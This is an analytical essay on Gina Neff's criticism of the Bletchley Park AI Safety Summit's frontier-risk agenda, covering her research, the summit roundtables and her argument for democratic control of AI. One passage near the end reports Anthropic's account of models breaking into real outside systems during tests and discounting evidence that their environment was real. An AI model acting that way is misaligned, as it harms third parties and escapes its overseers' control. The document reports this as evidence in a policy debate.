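# Gina Neff's criticism of the focus on frontier risk at AI safety summits

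## Gina Neff's work and the aims of the Bletchley Park summit

Gina Neff is a sociologist who studies how new technologies change work and everyday life. On 1 and 2 November 2023, the UK government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park to discuss the dangers of the most advanced AI models. Neff argued on the BBC, on other British stations and in writing that the meeting left out the policies most people care about. In the 26 October entry of her *AI Safety Summit Diary* (2023), a series of posts on her research centre's website, she said these included teaching people the skills to work with AI tools, strengthening existing regulators, and passing laws that fit the new problems. She did not oppose the summit, and in her 31 October entry she praised its attempt to look ahead at safety problems across borders.

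Neff disagreed with the organisers about which problems the prime minister should prioritise at a two-day summit with 27 other governments and the leading AI companies.

### Career and research

Neff took her first degree, in economics and Middle Eastern languages and cultures, at Columbia University in New York and later earned a doctorate in sociology there, according to *Professor Gina Neff*, her profile at Magdalene College, Cambridge, where she is a senior research fellow. Her book *Venture Labor* (2012) is about "Silicon Alley", the cluster of internet start-ups that grew up in New York in the 1990s. Many employees of these firms behaved like founders. They left well-paid jobs for stock options, which are rights to buy shares in the company at a fixed price and are worth nothing unless the share price rises above it. They also gave up regular hours for the chance to do creative work.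 Neff uses the term "venture labor" for this investment of time, energy and personal resources by people who did not own the business.

A start-up that pays its staff partly in options and can dismiss them easily passes on to them some of the uncertainty about whether its product will sell. Both sides gain if the company does well, but if it fails, the employee loses the salary and the options together, while the firm has kept its costs low in the meantime. In *How Entrepreneurs Came to Own Innovation*, a talk she gave at Microsoft Research while at the University of Washington, Neff placed this in a longer history of economic risk moving from society as a whole to the individual.

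For the book, Neff interviewed 54 internet employees and drew on the websites, blogs and magazines of the time. She also mapped who knew whom, partly by studying the industry's parties. Sherman (2014), reviewing the book in *Gina Neff, Venture Labor*, describes the three ways of handling risk that Neff found. Some workers accepted risk as long as the project had creative value for them. Some treated the job as a financial investment. Others weighed the risk of each job, project and company before committing, much as an insurer would.

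People found jobs and ideas through the parties. Over time, the artists and the business people drifted into separate circles, and when the market crashed in 2000, workers had fewer contacts outside their own circle to turn to. Many blamed themselves, rather than the market or the industry, for losing their jobs. Neff concluded that people who see a shared misfortune as a personal failure are less likely to act on it together.

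Interviews with 54 people in one industry and one city can reveal motives and pressures, but not what share of workers felt them. *Entrepreneuring the Good Life?* (Robinson, 2017) introduced a set of essays that applied Neff's concept to freelance journalists and others who accepted low pay and unstable income in return for some autonomy. Neff co-edited the collection and its contributors started from her concept, so it is better evidence of the concept's influence than of its accuracy.

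*Self-Tracking* (2016), which Neff wrote with Dawn Nafus, is about people who record their sleep, steps, calories or medicines with apps and wearable sensors. One chapter is titled "The Personal Gets Political", and the political question is mostly who controls the records. In Neff and Sutcliffe's *Exploring the world of self-tracking* (2017), an interview about the book, Neff pointed out that buyers assume the data from a device is theirs, while companies too often act as its sole owners. She also doubted the devices' medical value. Trials had found that activity trackers did not help people lose weight, most users gave up within six months, and doctors in her own research told her "I don't need more data; I need more resources."

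That remark illustrates what scholars call a *sociotechnical* approach, which treats a technology together with the people, organisations and rules around it. An engineer who looks at an activity tracker as a device will ask whether it counts steps correctly. A sociotechnical researcher also asks whether the doctor has time to read the figures, who may sell them, and whether an insurer could use them against the wearer, because even a perfectly accurate tracker can fail on these points.

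Neff does not oppose the technology. In the same interview, she defended the Quantified Self meetups, where enthusiasts compare their data, against academics who saw only a love of gadgets in them. She later became a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, a University of Oxford department that studies the social effects of the internet, and led research there on how organisations adopt AI. According to *Professor Gina Neff*, a profile from the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership (CISL), she also led the team behind the *A to Z of AI*, an educational website that formed part of Google's AI skills training and reached more than a million people. She co-wrote the textbook *Human-Centered Data Science*, published in 2022.

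By the time of the summit, Neff was running the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at the University of Cambridge, and she still is as of late 2026. She is also Professor of Responsible AI at Queen Mary University of London, where she belongs to the Digital Environment Research Institute. "Responsible AI" usually refers to research and practice meant to make AI systems fair, accountable and useful to the people they affect. Her third main post, according to RAi UK's *Professor Gina Neff*, is deputy chief executive of Responsible AI UK, a research programme that Queen Mary University of London's *Professor Gina Neff* describes as a £33 million investment. The money comes through UK Research and Innovation, the national funding agency, so Neff had a leading role in a state-funded programme when she criticised the government's agenda in 2023. Her board memberships include Reset.tech,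 the Institute for the Future of Work and the Social Science Research Council.

In the summit diary entry for 25 October, Neff wrote that she researches the effects of digital technology "on workers and workplaces and in our everyday lives". Someone with that background will tend to think first about technology's effects in offices and clinics, whereas the government had started with different concerns.

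### What the government set out to do

The summit focused on *frontier AI*. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event, defines this as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The threshold rises as models improve, so a model that met it in 2023 would not meet it now. The government also included a few narrow systems, built for a single task, that might have dangerous capabilities.

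Within that field it chose two categories of risk. Misuse means that somebody with bad intentions gets help from a model, for instance with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Loss of control means that an advanced system acts against the values and intentions of the people who are supposed to direct it. The government then gave the summit five objectives:

- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need to act on them;
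- a process for further international cooperation on frontier AI safety;
- measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer;
- areas for joint research, including ways to evaluate what models can do and new standards to support governance;
- a demonstration of how safe development would let people use AI for good around the world.

Critics often said this agenda was about *existential risk*, the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently and drastically damages humanity's prospects. The standard example is a system that becomes more capable than people, has different goals from theirs, and can no longer be corrected or switched off. The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks* reports that some experts think this could end in human disempowerment or extinction. The term only partly fits the summit. The government's introduction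 does not use the word "existential". Loss of control fits the term better than misuse, which would include a cyberattack that closed hospitals for a week but did not threaten the species.

*Present harms*, by contrast, are damage that AI systems already in use do to people. Six days after the summit closed, Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had served as the prime minister's representative for it, told MPs about an example found by the government's own researchers (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). The researchers asked a language model questions while varying hints about the user's social class. The model gave less ambitious advice when the hints suggested that the user was working class. This could already affect a teenager who asks for careers advice.

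The line between present and future risks is blurry, and Clifford rejected it outright. He considered 2024 the near term and expected that year's models to have ten to a hundred times the investment of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, which had reportedly cost about $60 million to train. He argued for holding a safety meeting quickly, before the next generation arrived, because neither the government nor the developers could tell in advance what such models would be able to do, and by default almost anyone would have access to them.

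The government also argued for a narrow scope on the grounds that a broader summit would duplicate existing work. It did not deny that AI could spread misinformation, discriminate, or automate jobs on a large scale. It held that the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process were already dealing with these problems abroad, as was the work that followed its white paper on AI regulation at home. Yet the introduction defines AI safety very broadly, as the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, including economic and psychological ones. On that definition, most of what Neff wanted to discuss was also a safety matter, which the government had assigned elsewhere.

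Whether that was reasonable depends a good deal on how well the other processes worked, which campaigners doubted. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, told PoliticsHome that British public bodies were already using automated decisions in ways that exposed people to error and bias "on a massive scale". If she was right, domestic regulation was failing while the summit relied on it. A defender of the summit could answer that this was a reason to fix domestic regulation, and that a meeting with the Chinese and American governments was a poor place to do so.

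### The guest list

The UK government wanted a small meeting and set a limit of around 100 participants, but its list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), names 120 governments and organisations: 46 academic and civil-society bodies, 40 companies and industry groups, 27 foreign governments and 7 multilateral organisations. The 46 include groups best known for work on present harms, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, as well as the Centre for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, which are best known for warnings about catastrophe. Emran Mian, the senior civil servant who appeared before the committee with Clifford, used this mixture to argue that the press had "massively oversold" the split between the two camps.

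A list of organisations shows little about influence, however, because it does not record how many people each body sent or how long they spoke. Helen Margetts, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute who attended the first day, described herself in *Professor Helen Margetts shares her insights on the AI Safety Summit* as one of very few academics there, and said the narrow focus on existential risks had lowered her expectations beforehand. Responsible AI UK is also on the list, but that does not establish that Neff herself attended.

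The second day had a separate invitation list. Ministers from all the countries, including China, continued in one session led by the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan. In another, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met a smaller group of like-minded governments and nine AI developers to agree on safety tests of new models before release. Clifford said the sessions were separate for security reasons, because the tests were intrusive and the governments had to trust one another.

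The government offered everybody else other ways to take part. Before the summit it held four official events with the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, the trade body techUK and the Royal Society, and said the results would inform the planning. Neff took part in the Royal Society event on 25 October, where scientists and officials tried to identify the risks of AI across their disciplines. Clifford and Donelan also answered questions from the public on social media. The AI Fringe, a programme of public events in London and elsewhere around the summit, was open to groups that had no place at Bletchley Park.

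### A disagreement older than the summit

The summit did not settle researchers' existing disagreement over which risks should come first. *After the Summit* (2023), a University of Southampton paper, called it reasonable to argue that problems such as privacy and deceptive content belonged in the summit's core focus, because for many people these are what is wrong with AI. Two Oxford professors, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), were still arguing in *Expert Comment* that the public should demand more than promises of economic growth from companies that warn of the existential risks of their own products.

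The sources on Neff's role answer different questions. Her interviews and diary entries, read alongside the government's papers and testimony, establish who said what and when, but not whether the agenda was a mistake. Political arguments about who should decide on AI show what each side assumes, and readers can accept or reject these arguments without new data. Studies of AI in use show how particular systems affected particular people, in a workplace or on a street with police cameras. Even a very good study of this kind cannot estimate the chance that a future model will help someone build a biological weapon, one of the risks at the top of the government's list.

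## What Neff said about the summit, and how the criticism holds up

Neff made two criticisms of the Bletchley Park summit. In 2023 she objected that its agenda left out the policies she thought mattered most to people. In January 2025 she objected to the authority that AI companies had claimed there. The government's papers show fairly well what the delegates discussed, but less well how the companies presented themselves.

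### The diary, the broadcasts and the letter

Neff published seven diary posts between 26 October and 9 November 2023. In the first, she wrote that AI safety was more than "a technical problem" or a worry for the future, since employers and workers were already dealing with it. She had spent that evening on a panel at the Royal Society. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reports that she warned the audience about new monopolies in AI infrastructure and a few firms dictating the terms of the economy. She said those questions "aren't on the table at the summit".

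The next day she went back to the Royal Society to hear Rishi Sunak set out his plans. She welcomed the speech, then listed three policies she found missing: skills, stronger regulators and new legislation. Britain has no single AI regulator, so strengthening regulation meant giving more capacity to bodies that each apply their own rules in one sector. Neff repeated the point that day on the BBC's Six O'Clock News and Radio 4, and discussed the summit's agenda on Times Radio and the podcast Newscast.

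On 1 November, as the summit opened, Neff discussed AI-generated images of child sexual abuse on Radio 4's Woman's Hour with Emma Hardy of the Internet Watch Foundation. Neff was concerned that AI tools had put this kind of abuse within reach of many more people. That evening she told Andrew Marr on LBC, a talk radio station, that most people's concerns were not up for discussion at the summit. According to Neff, he replied that she had given him a "prickle of optimism" about regulation.

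Her letter to The Times replied to William Hague, the former foreign secretary, who had written about AI and extremism. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Letter in The Times* (2023) summarises her argument that wiping personal data will not keep people safe online unless independent researchers can also see the platforms' data. Otherwise, she wrote, regulators are asking the companies to "mark their own homework". Sunak had used the same image about AI developers a week earlier.

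Neff did not dismiss frontier risk. On 2 November she wrote that without meaningful regulation the risks of frontier models become a burden on "us", treating those risks as real and raising the question of who would bear them. When a Canadian broadcaster asked her whether the summit was a good starting point, she praised its "horizon scanning", or looking for problems before they arrive, and agreed with Sunak that the world's leading AI powers all had to take part. She even expected sociotechnical approaches to be "well represented" at Bletchley Park, because Genevieve Bell and Alondra Nelson, two prominent social scientists, would be there. That expectation is somewhat at odds with her remark at the Royal Society that the summit would not discuss how AI was remaking society.

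According to the diary, Neff was at the AI Fringe on both days of the summit and also went to Cambridge on the second. It mentions no visit to Bletchley Park, where the summit was held. At the Fringe's opening day, Linda Bonyo, the founder of Lawyers Hub, described her journey to Britain and asked about the other 10,000 African lawyers who could not get a visa. Neff took this as a lesson about "what is lost when we close access to these conversations". In her last post, written after a meeting of British and Indian researchers, she called for more cooperation across borders.

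### What the delegates discussed

The UK government published the summit programme on 16 October, ten days before Neff's BBC interviews. It listed eight roundtables for the first day, four on risks and four on what developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) contains a short summary of each roundtable, agreed with its chair. The table compares these summaries with Neff's three policies.

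| Roundtable | Skills | Stronger regulators | Legislation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Misuse of frontier AI | No | No | No, only a general call for government action |
| 2. Unpredictable advances | No | No | No |
| 3. Loss of control | No | No | In part: possible restrictions on development, or a pause |
| 4. Integration into society | No | In part: better use of existing tools | In part: clearer rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property |
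| 5. What developers should do | No | In part: outside benchmarks from the new safety institutes | Yes: company policies do not replace regulation |
| 6. What national policymakers should do | Yes: education and skills | In part: more capacity across governments | Yes: regulation alongside innovation, including product safety laws |
| 7. What the international community should do | No | No | No |
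| 8. What scientists should do | No | No | No |

Half of the roundtables touched on at least one of her policies, and the sixth covered all three. Skills came up again on the second day, when a session under the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, concluded that governments should support skills "for the wider public", according to the second-day volume of the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Participants also discussed monopoly, which Neff had told the Royal Society was off the table. The eighth roundtable warned of a concentration of power like that seen with the internet, and the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records a discussion of market concentration. It also records that several participants wanted to put the companies' voluntary commitments on a legal footing in due course.

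"Not on the table" was therefore wrong as a description of the talks. Neff could have known part of this in advance, because the October programme listed a discussion of licensing and accountability in the session for national policymakers. None of its eight descriptions mentioned skills, though the programme did include a panel on AI in education. The summaries are also limited evidence, because each is only a handful of bullet points, and a line about skills might represent an hour's argument or one remark that nobody took up.

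Her criticism holds up better against what the summit decided. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union called fairness, bias, privacy and regulation "critically important". Their agenda for frontier risk was to build a shared scientific understanding of the dangers and develop national policies to keep people safe from them. The main practical results were an international scientific report, a plan for governments to test new models before release, and a British AI Safety Institute to do some of that testing. None of these measures trains office workers or gives existing regulators more staff. Allen & Overy, a law firm, noted that no regulators were present at the summit, although Britain's data protection, competition, communications and financial regulators took part in an AI Fringe event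 through their joint forum.

The government could reply that it had given the fourth roundtable to AI's effects on society and left the wider problems to other international bodies and domestic policy. The roundtable was a serious session, chaired by Marietje Schaake, a prominent critic of the technology companies. Its summary calls the societal risks of known frontier AI "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, judged the summit a substantive contribution and noted that officials had justified its precise scope by pointing to the other international bodies.

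The reply works well for two of Neff's three policies. Teaching British adults to use AI and paying for British regulators are jobs for the British government, and a declaration signed by China and Brazil would not have done either. The reply works less well for the third, legislation. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said that Britain would not "rush to regulate" and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The government was therefore leaving new law to a domestic process while its prime minister argued against rushing that process. In comments to the University of Oxford (2023), Ana Valdivia, a lecturer at the Oxford Internet Institute, read the roundtable summaries as a case for regulation.

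### Whether warnings of extinction distract the public

Other critics went further than Neff and argued that talk of extinction makes people forget about present harms. Ben Brooks of the AI company Stability AI made a similar point on the same Royal Society panel, saying that the emphasis on frontier risks narrowed attention to a few speculative dangers and ignored everyday ones. Neff did not make the claim about public opinion in her diary or her 2025 essay, but it often accompanies hers, and researchers can test it.

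Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 for their paper *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. The experiments had 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

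Everyone then rated various outcomes. Depending on the study, they rated how capable AI was of causing an outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. If extinction headlines distract people from present harms, those who read them should have rated those harms lower than the control group did.

For the most part, the extinction headlines did not distract readers from AI's immediate harms. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm rose slightly in the first study, by 0.18 points, and showed no reliable change in the third. One result in the second study did suggest distraction. Readers of extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the study's many tests,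 that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it did not recur in the third study, which had more participants. People in every group in the third study also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

This last finding gives Neff some support. She had said that her policies were the ones people care about, and these respondents worried more about bias, misinformation and lost jobs than about extinction. But Hoes and Gilardi asked about risks, not about tax breaks for training or regulators' budgets. Their participants also came from an online panel balanced for gender and ideology rather than from a random sample of the population.

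The experiments cannot show whether the summit displaced other policies. Survey respondents can rate both extinction and biased hiring software as serious risks, but a government has limited ministers, officials and time to deal with them. Sunak had put £100 million into a taskforce that, as Computer Weekly reported, concentrated on risks to public safety and global security. Finding out whether this left regulators worse off would require data on budgets, staffing and legislative timetables, and some way to estimate what ministers would have done without the warnings about frontier AI.

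Reviews of the wider debate disagree about how far the distraction argument fails. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, found it largely unsupported in both policy and public discussion, because attention to immediate harms had held steady or grown. That attention could still have grown more slowly than it would have otherwise. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the Zurich experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Hoes also qualified her claim, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

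### The companies as experts

In *Can Democracy Survive AI?*, an essay for the journal Sociologica, Neff (2025) returned briefly to the Bletchley Park summit. She wrote that companies had "set themselves up as the only true experts" and had implied that no government could ever regulate well enough to deal with "so-called existential threats". She argued that they were presenting themselves, rather than democratic governments, as humanity's only hope. In this passage, she doesn't name or quote any company at the summit.

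"So-called" sounds sceptical, and a few sentences later Neff writes of "the existential risks of climate change" without that qualifier. But she does not compare the two probabilities, and she does not say in the essay, the diary or the published summaries of her letter and LBC interview how likely she thinks AI is to cause a catastrophe on that scale. Her objection is about who gets to decide what to do about the risk, so it would stand even for someone who thought extinction quite likely.

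Some of what Sunak said that October fits her description. He told the Royal Society that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it. He cited the developers' warnings as a reason for political leaders to act, and was proud that the companies had trusted Britain with privileged access to their models. That access depended on the companies' permission, which left the government in a weak position to contradict what they said about their models.

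But Sunak drew the opposite conclusion from the one Neff attributes to the companies. He said governments should not rely on the developers to check themselves and that only governments could properly assess national security risks. At the summit, participants in the session chaired by his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, concluded that company policies were "just the baseline". The government chose an academic, Yoshua Bengio, to lead the scientific report. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google joined the safety-testing session described in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), and those taking part agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models. The plan was voluntary, so governments still depended on the companies' cooperation.

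Government did depend on company expertise in 2023, and ministers admitted it. The summit's papers don't support the stronger claim that the companies thought regulation could never work. They are a poor place to look for such support, though, because officials wrote them to record agreement, and an executive may have said something quite different to a minister in private.

### Paris, Delhi and the events of 2026

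Later hosts widened the agenda. The AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 followed a smaller meeting in Seoul and drew almost 1,000 people from business, government and civil society on its first day, according to AI for Good, a United Nations programme. The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the work Bengio was commissioned to do at Bletchley, was "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that preferred "tools not rules". *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, criticised the organisers for turning to "boosterism" and neglecting the gravity of more advanced AI. Torchio and Tasin asked in the subtitle of *The Paris Summit* whether it was goodbye to global AI safety.

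People concerned with present harms were not satisfied either. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Euronews (2025) that the Paris declaration did not adequately address "real-world risks and harms". Britain and the United States declined to sign it, and Britain cited national security.

India held the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Its seven themes, which Diplomatic Courier (2026) lists, included human capital and social inclusion alongside safe and trusted AI, so a subject close to the first policy Neff had said was missing now had its own theme. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading the benefits of AI. Kapoor (2026), in *India AI summit*, reported that the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, both still called for safety in their speeches. The heads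 of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were on the guest list, and Krishnan (2026), in *India's AI governance push takes center stage at summit*, reported warnings against letting the big technology companies influence the rules.

The Paris and Delhi summits cast some doubt on the idea that the focus on frontier risk kept present harms off the agenda. Their hosts gave frontier risk less space, but much of the freed space went to investment and growth. Addressing Neff's complaint about scope could broaden a summit without producing stronger regulators or new laws, and the companies could still have a prominent place there.

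Events in 2026 strengthened the case for the subjects Sunak had chosen. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (September 2026) described four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. In 2023 the roundtable on loss of control had described the systems of the time as fairly easy to control, with little ability to act in the real world, and had expected that to change, as it did within three years. These incidents are little evidence of how probable extinction is, but they make the horizon scanning that Neff praised look worthwhile. They also fit her remark that safety is more than a technical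 problem, since human error in setting up the tests helped cause them.

Two months later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. Axios (December 2026) reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to its own advantage.

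Amodei wants the state to be able to stop his own company's work, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AI companies consider regulation useless against extreme risks. Neff's worry about authority still holds in a narrower form, because a company that drafts the rules can influence which dangers they cover and which competitors can afford to comply. Sacks shares some of that suspicion, but he used it to argue against a proposal for regulation, whereas Neff has asked for more public oversight. She does not appear to have commented publicly on the incidents or on Amodei's plan.

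## Her argument for democratic control of AI

Neff's remark about the companies at Bletchley Park is a short passage in a longer argument. She first made the argument in a talk at Columbia University in November 2024, in the week of Donald Trump's re-election. The talk marked the 25th anniversary of a research centre founded by her former teacher, David Stark. In *Can Democracy Survive AI?*, an essay based on the talk, Neff recalled that she and her colleagues at the centre had once expected digital technology to make politics freer and had not foreseen that it would concentrate power.

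### Whether technologies have politics

The essay starts from *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) by the political theorist Langdon Winner. His best-known example is the low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. According to a biography of the planner Robert Moses, he kept them low so that Black New Yorkers could not easily reach Jones Beach, but historians now largely discount that account of his motives. Neff thinks Winner could be right about technology even if he was wrong about the bridges. She argues that large technical systems have a momentum of their own, which can favour some people over others whatever the designers intended.

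Winner made two claims. The first was that a design can settle a dispute in somebody's favour, as the low bridges supposedly did, even though another design would have settled it differently. A county can still rebuild such a bridge. The second was that some technologies need a particular kind of authority to work at all. He gave the example of the atomic bomb, which requires a strict chain of command. No country could run a nuclear arsenal by popular vote, so the case for democratic control of AI depends a good deal on whether AI is more like the bridges or the bomb.

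Neff defines democracy as a system in which decisions are accountable and transparent to the public. She also agrees with the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis that people should have an effective voice in the decisions that affect their lives, including at work. By that standard, free elections are not enough if employees have no say over the software that sets their shifts. A supermarket that chose its tills without asking the cashiers would have failed this demanding standard before AI, so Neff has to show that AI makes the problem worse.

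### The four premises

Her first premise is that AI centralises power and control. Neff cites a 2017 lecture in which the AI scholar Kate Crawford traced the name of the European supercomputer Mare Nostrum ("our sea") to Roman imperialism and Italian Fascism. Neff says that private cloud computing now drives AI, rather than public machines like that one, and that two American companies control 55% of the world's cloud capacity. She explains this concentration through Amazon, whose early success in one market gave it power in another. The company began with books because the trade already had well-structured data, and later rented out its computing infrastructure to other firms.

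Neff doesn't give a source for the 55% figure, name the two companies or say how she measures capacity, which could mean servers or sales. If the true share were several points lower, the market would still be highly concentrated. But the figure covers all cloud computing, including payroll systems and film streaming, so it is only an indirect measure of control over AI. The supercomputer's name is much weaker evidence, because it doesn't show what researchers did with the machine.

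*Generative AI* (Glenster and Gilbert, 2023), a Cambridge policy brief whose foreword Neff co-signed, gives a better explanation of the concentration. A leading Nvidia chip cost $10,000 at the time, and training one large model took thousands of them. Glenster and Gilbert expected a few developers to dominate and then raise their prices. They also pointed out that firms building applications on these models could easily switch developers, which limits the power of any single one.

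Her second premise is that stories about AI support an ideology of growth. The British government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan on 13 January 2025, the day before Neff submitted her essay. She complains that politicians are sprinkling AI "like fairy dust" over economic problems. She cites Peter Kyle, a government minister, as saying that existing AI could raise productivity growth to 5% a year for five years. Neff calls this a two- to five-fold increase, which implies a starting rate of 1% to 2.5%.

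Later estimates support her doubts about Kyle's number. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, cites an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British productivity growth over a decade. Even adding the top of that range to the highest starting rate that Neff's multiples allow gives 3.8%. That would still be a large gain, as the committee calculates that the economy could be up to £400 billion bigger after ten years. Neff also asks who would get the money and where. She argues that AI relies on people in poorer countries who clean and label data for low pay, unseen by most users.

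Her third premise is that the people who promote AI put efficiency before accountability. Neff quotes two American policy specialists, Ami Fields-Meyer and Janet Haven, who wrote that AI systems cause harm "for which people cannot easily seek redress". She praises the Biden White House for its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022), which asked companies to tell people when a system was making decisions about them and to let them opt out. But the blueprint was not legislation, and she argues that it could not check the companies' market power.

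Whether this premise holds depends more on governments than on AI. A council that uses software to sort benefit claims could also give every claimant an explanation and an appeal to a human official. The council would then save less staff time, so efficiency and accountability do conflict to some degree, but councillors or Parliament can decide how much of that saving to give up.

Neff words her last premise most strongly, writing that AI represents "absolute control coupled with unchecked, unaccountable power". She argues that companies ask for public investment in data centres, electricity and cables while making the important choices out of public view. She adds that Microsoft, Google and Amazon have admitted in their environmental reports that large language models are causing them to miss their carbon goals. Her passage on Bletchley Park is part of the same argument.

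The word "absolute" is too strong, and other parts of the essay contradict it. Neff describes people who resist AI tools or modify them at work, and she names environmental reporting as one of the few ways the public can influence large technology companies. A company that has to publish a missed target is accountable, if only weakly. She gives no figures from the reports, so the essay does not show how far the companies have missed their goals or how much of the shortfall comes from AI.

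### The nature of AI or its owners

If AI is anti-democratic by nature, as Winner thought the atomic bomb was, even a publicly owned system under a strict regulator would centralise control, and the remedy would be to use much less AI. If AI is anti-democratic because ownership is concentrated and rules are weak, competition policy, new laws and a stronger voice for workers could make it more democratic.

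Neff sometimes presents AI as inherently anti-democratic and sometimes ties the problem to its current form and who controls it. In her paper's abstract, she writes of AI's "inherent tendencies toward centralization and control", and in the heading above her fourth premise she calls its power "antithetical to democracy". Elsewhere she limits the claim to "today's instantiation" of the technology. She cites Marietje Schaake's view that weak competition partly explains technology companies' behaviour. She also makes her conclusion conditional, saying that the results will be anti-democratic if we leave the decisions to the heads of those companies.

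Neff was more cautious three months later in *Whether democracy can survive AI will depend on us*, an article published by the University of Cambridge in April 2025. She wrote that AI can be seen as inherently anti-democratic "in some ways", and tied the four premises to AI "as it exists now". She said that AI systems could strengthen elections and help frontline public workers, and that people were already modifying AI tools to direct council resources to groups that had received too little. These points are inconsistent with the idea that AI is anti-democratic by nature.

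The reformist reading also fits her evidence better. Market shares, investment plans and missing laws are facts about companies and governments, and politicians tell the growth story. The best candidate for a cause within the technology itself is the cost of training, which favours large organisations whoever owns them. This tendency is strong, but governments can work against it, for instance by paying for shared computing facilities.

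Open-weight models are an obvious counterexample to the first premise. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models without asking permission. This would not be possible if the technology centralised power by nature. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reports that Chinese developers are releasing more and more of these models, and that they are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control after release.

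Openly released models weaken the rest of her argument less. Many users will still rent computers from a cloud company, and a developer, often abroad, still chooses the training data and decides when to publish. Spreading a model widely doesn't make those decisions accountable. The committee lists weak safeguards for "irreversible release" among the gaps in British policy, because nobody can recall the weights if a model proves dangerous. By Neff's definition, a firm that makes such a decision alone acts undemocratically even when it gives its product away.

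Neff's essay is interpretive and argues from a handful of examples. These can show that AI sometimes concentrates power and can suggest how, but they cannot show that it usually does, because she chose them to fit the argument and does not compare them with cases that went the other way, like the council tools in her own article. A stronger test would compare similar systems in countries with different laws, or follow market concentration over time. The story of the bridges shows the risk of relying on examples, since it persuaded readers for decades although the historical evidence for it was poor.

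### Policies for skills, work and research

Neff's practical proposals are reformist. The earliest is in the 2023 policy brief, published shortly before the Bletchley Park summit. Glenster and Gilbert thought it unrealistic for Britain to lead the world in building large models, given the money and computing power required. They wanted Britain to lead in applying the models responsibly, and proposed tax incentives for businesses that did so, more capacity for regulators, and an AI bill to put ethical principles into law. In her summit diary, Neff described the brief as building on Britain's "world-leading position in responsible AI" and mentioned tax breaks for investment in AI skills.

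The brief is more favorable to growth than the 2025 essay because it was meant to raise productivity. The two are compatible if Neff objects to making growth the only goal, which is how she puts it in the essay. Glenster and Gilbert also stayed out of the debate about existential risk, partly because a government taskforce was already working on AI safety.

The government now shares part of their diagnosis. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said in autumn 2026 that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). But he used this to argue against new legislation, whereas Glenster and Gilbert had asked for a bill. It is unclear whether their tax proposal influenced any minister.

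The proposal closest to Neff's research is a draft law on AI at work, published in April 2024 by the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British trade unions. The barristers Allen and Masters wrote the draft, titled *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill*. Neff's centre helped with the administration. She co-chaired the advisory committee with Kate Bell of the TUC, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Draft law calls for protections at work when employers use AI* (2024). The committee met three times and included unions, the trade body techUK and MPs from several parties. The TUC stresses that the policy in the bill is its own, so not every clause necessarily reflects Neff's opinion.

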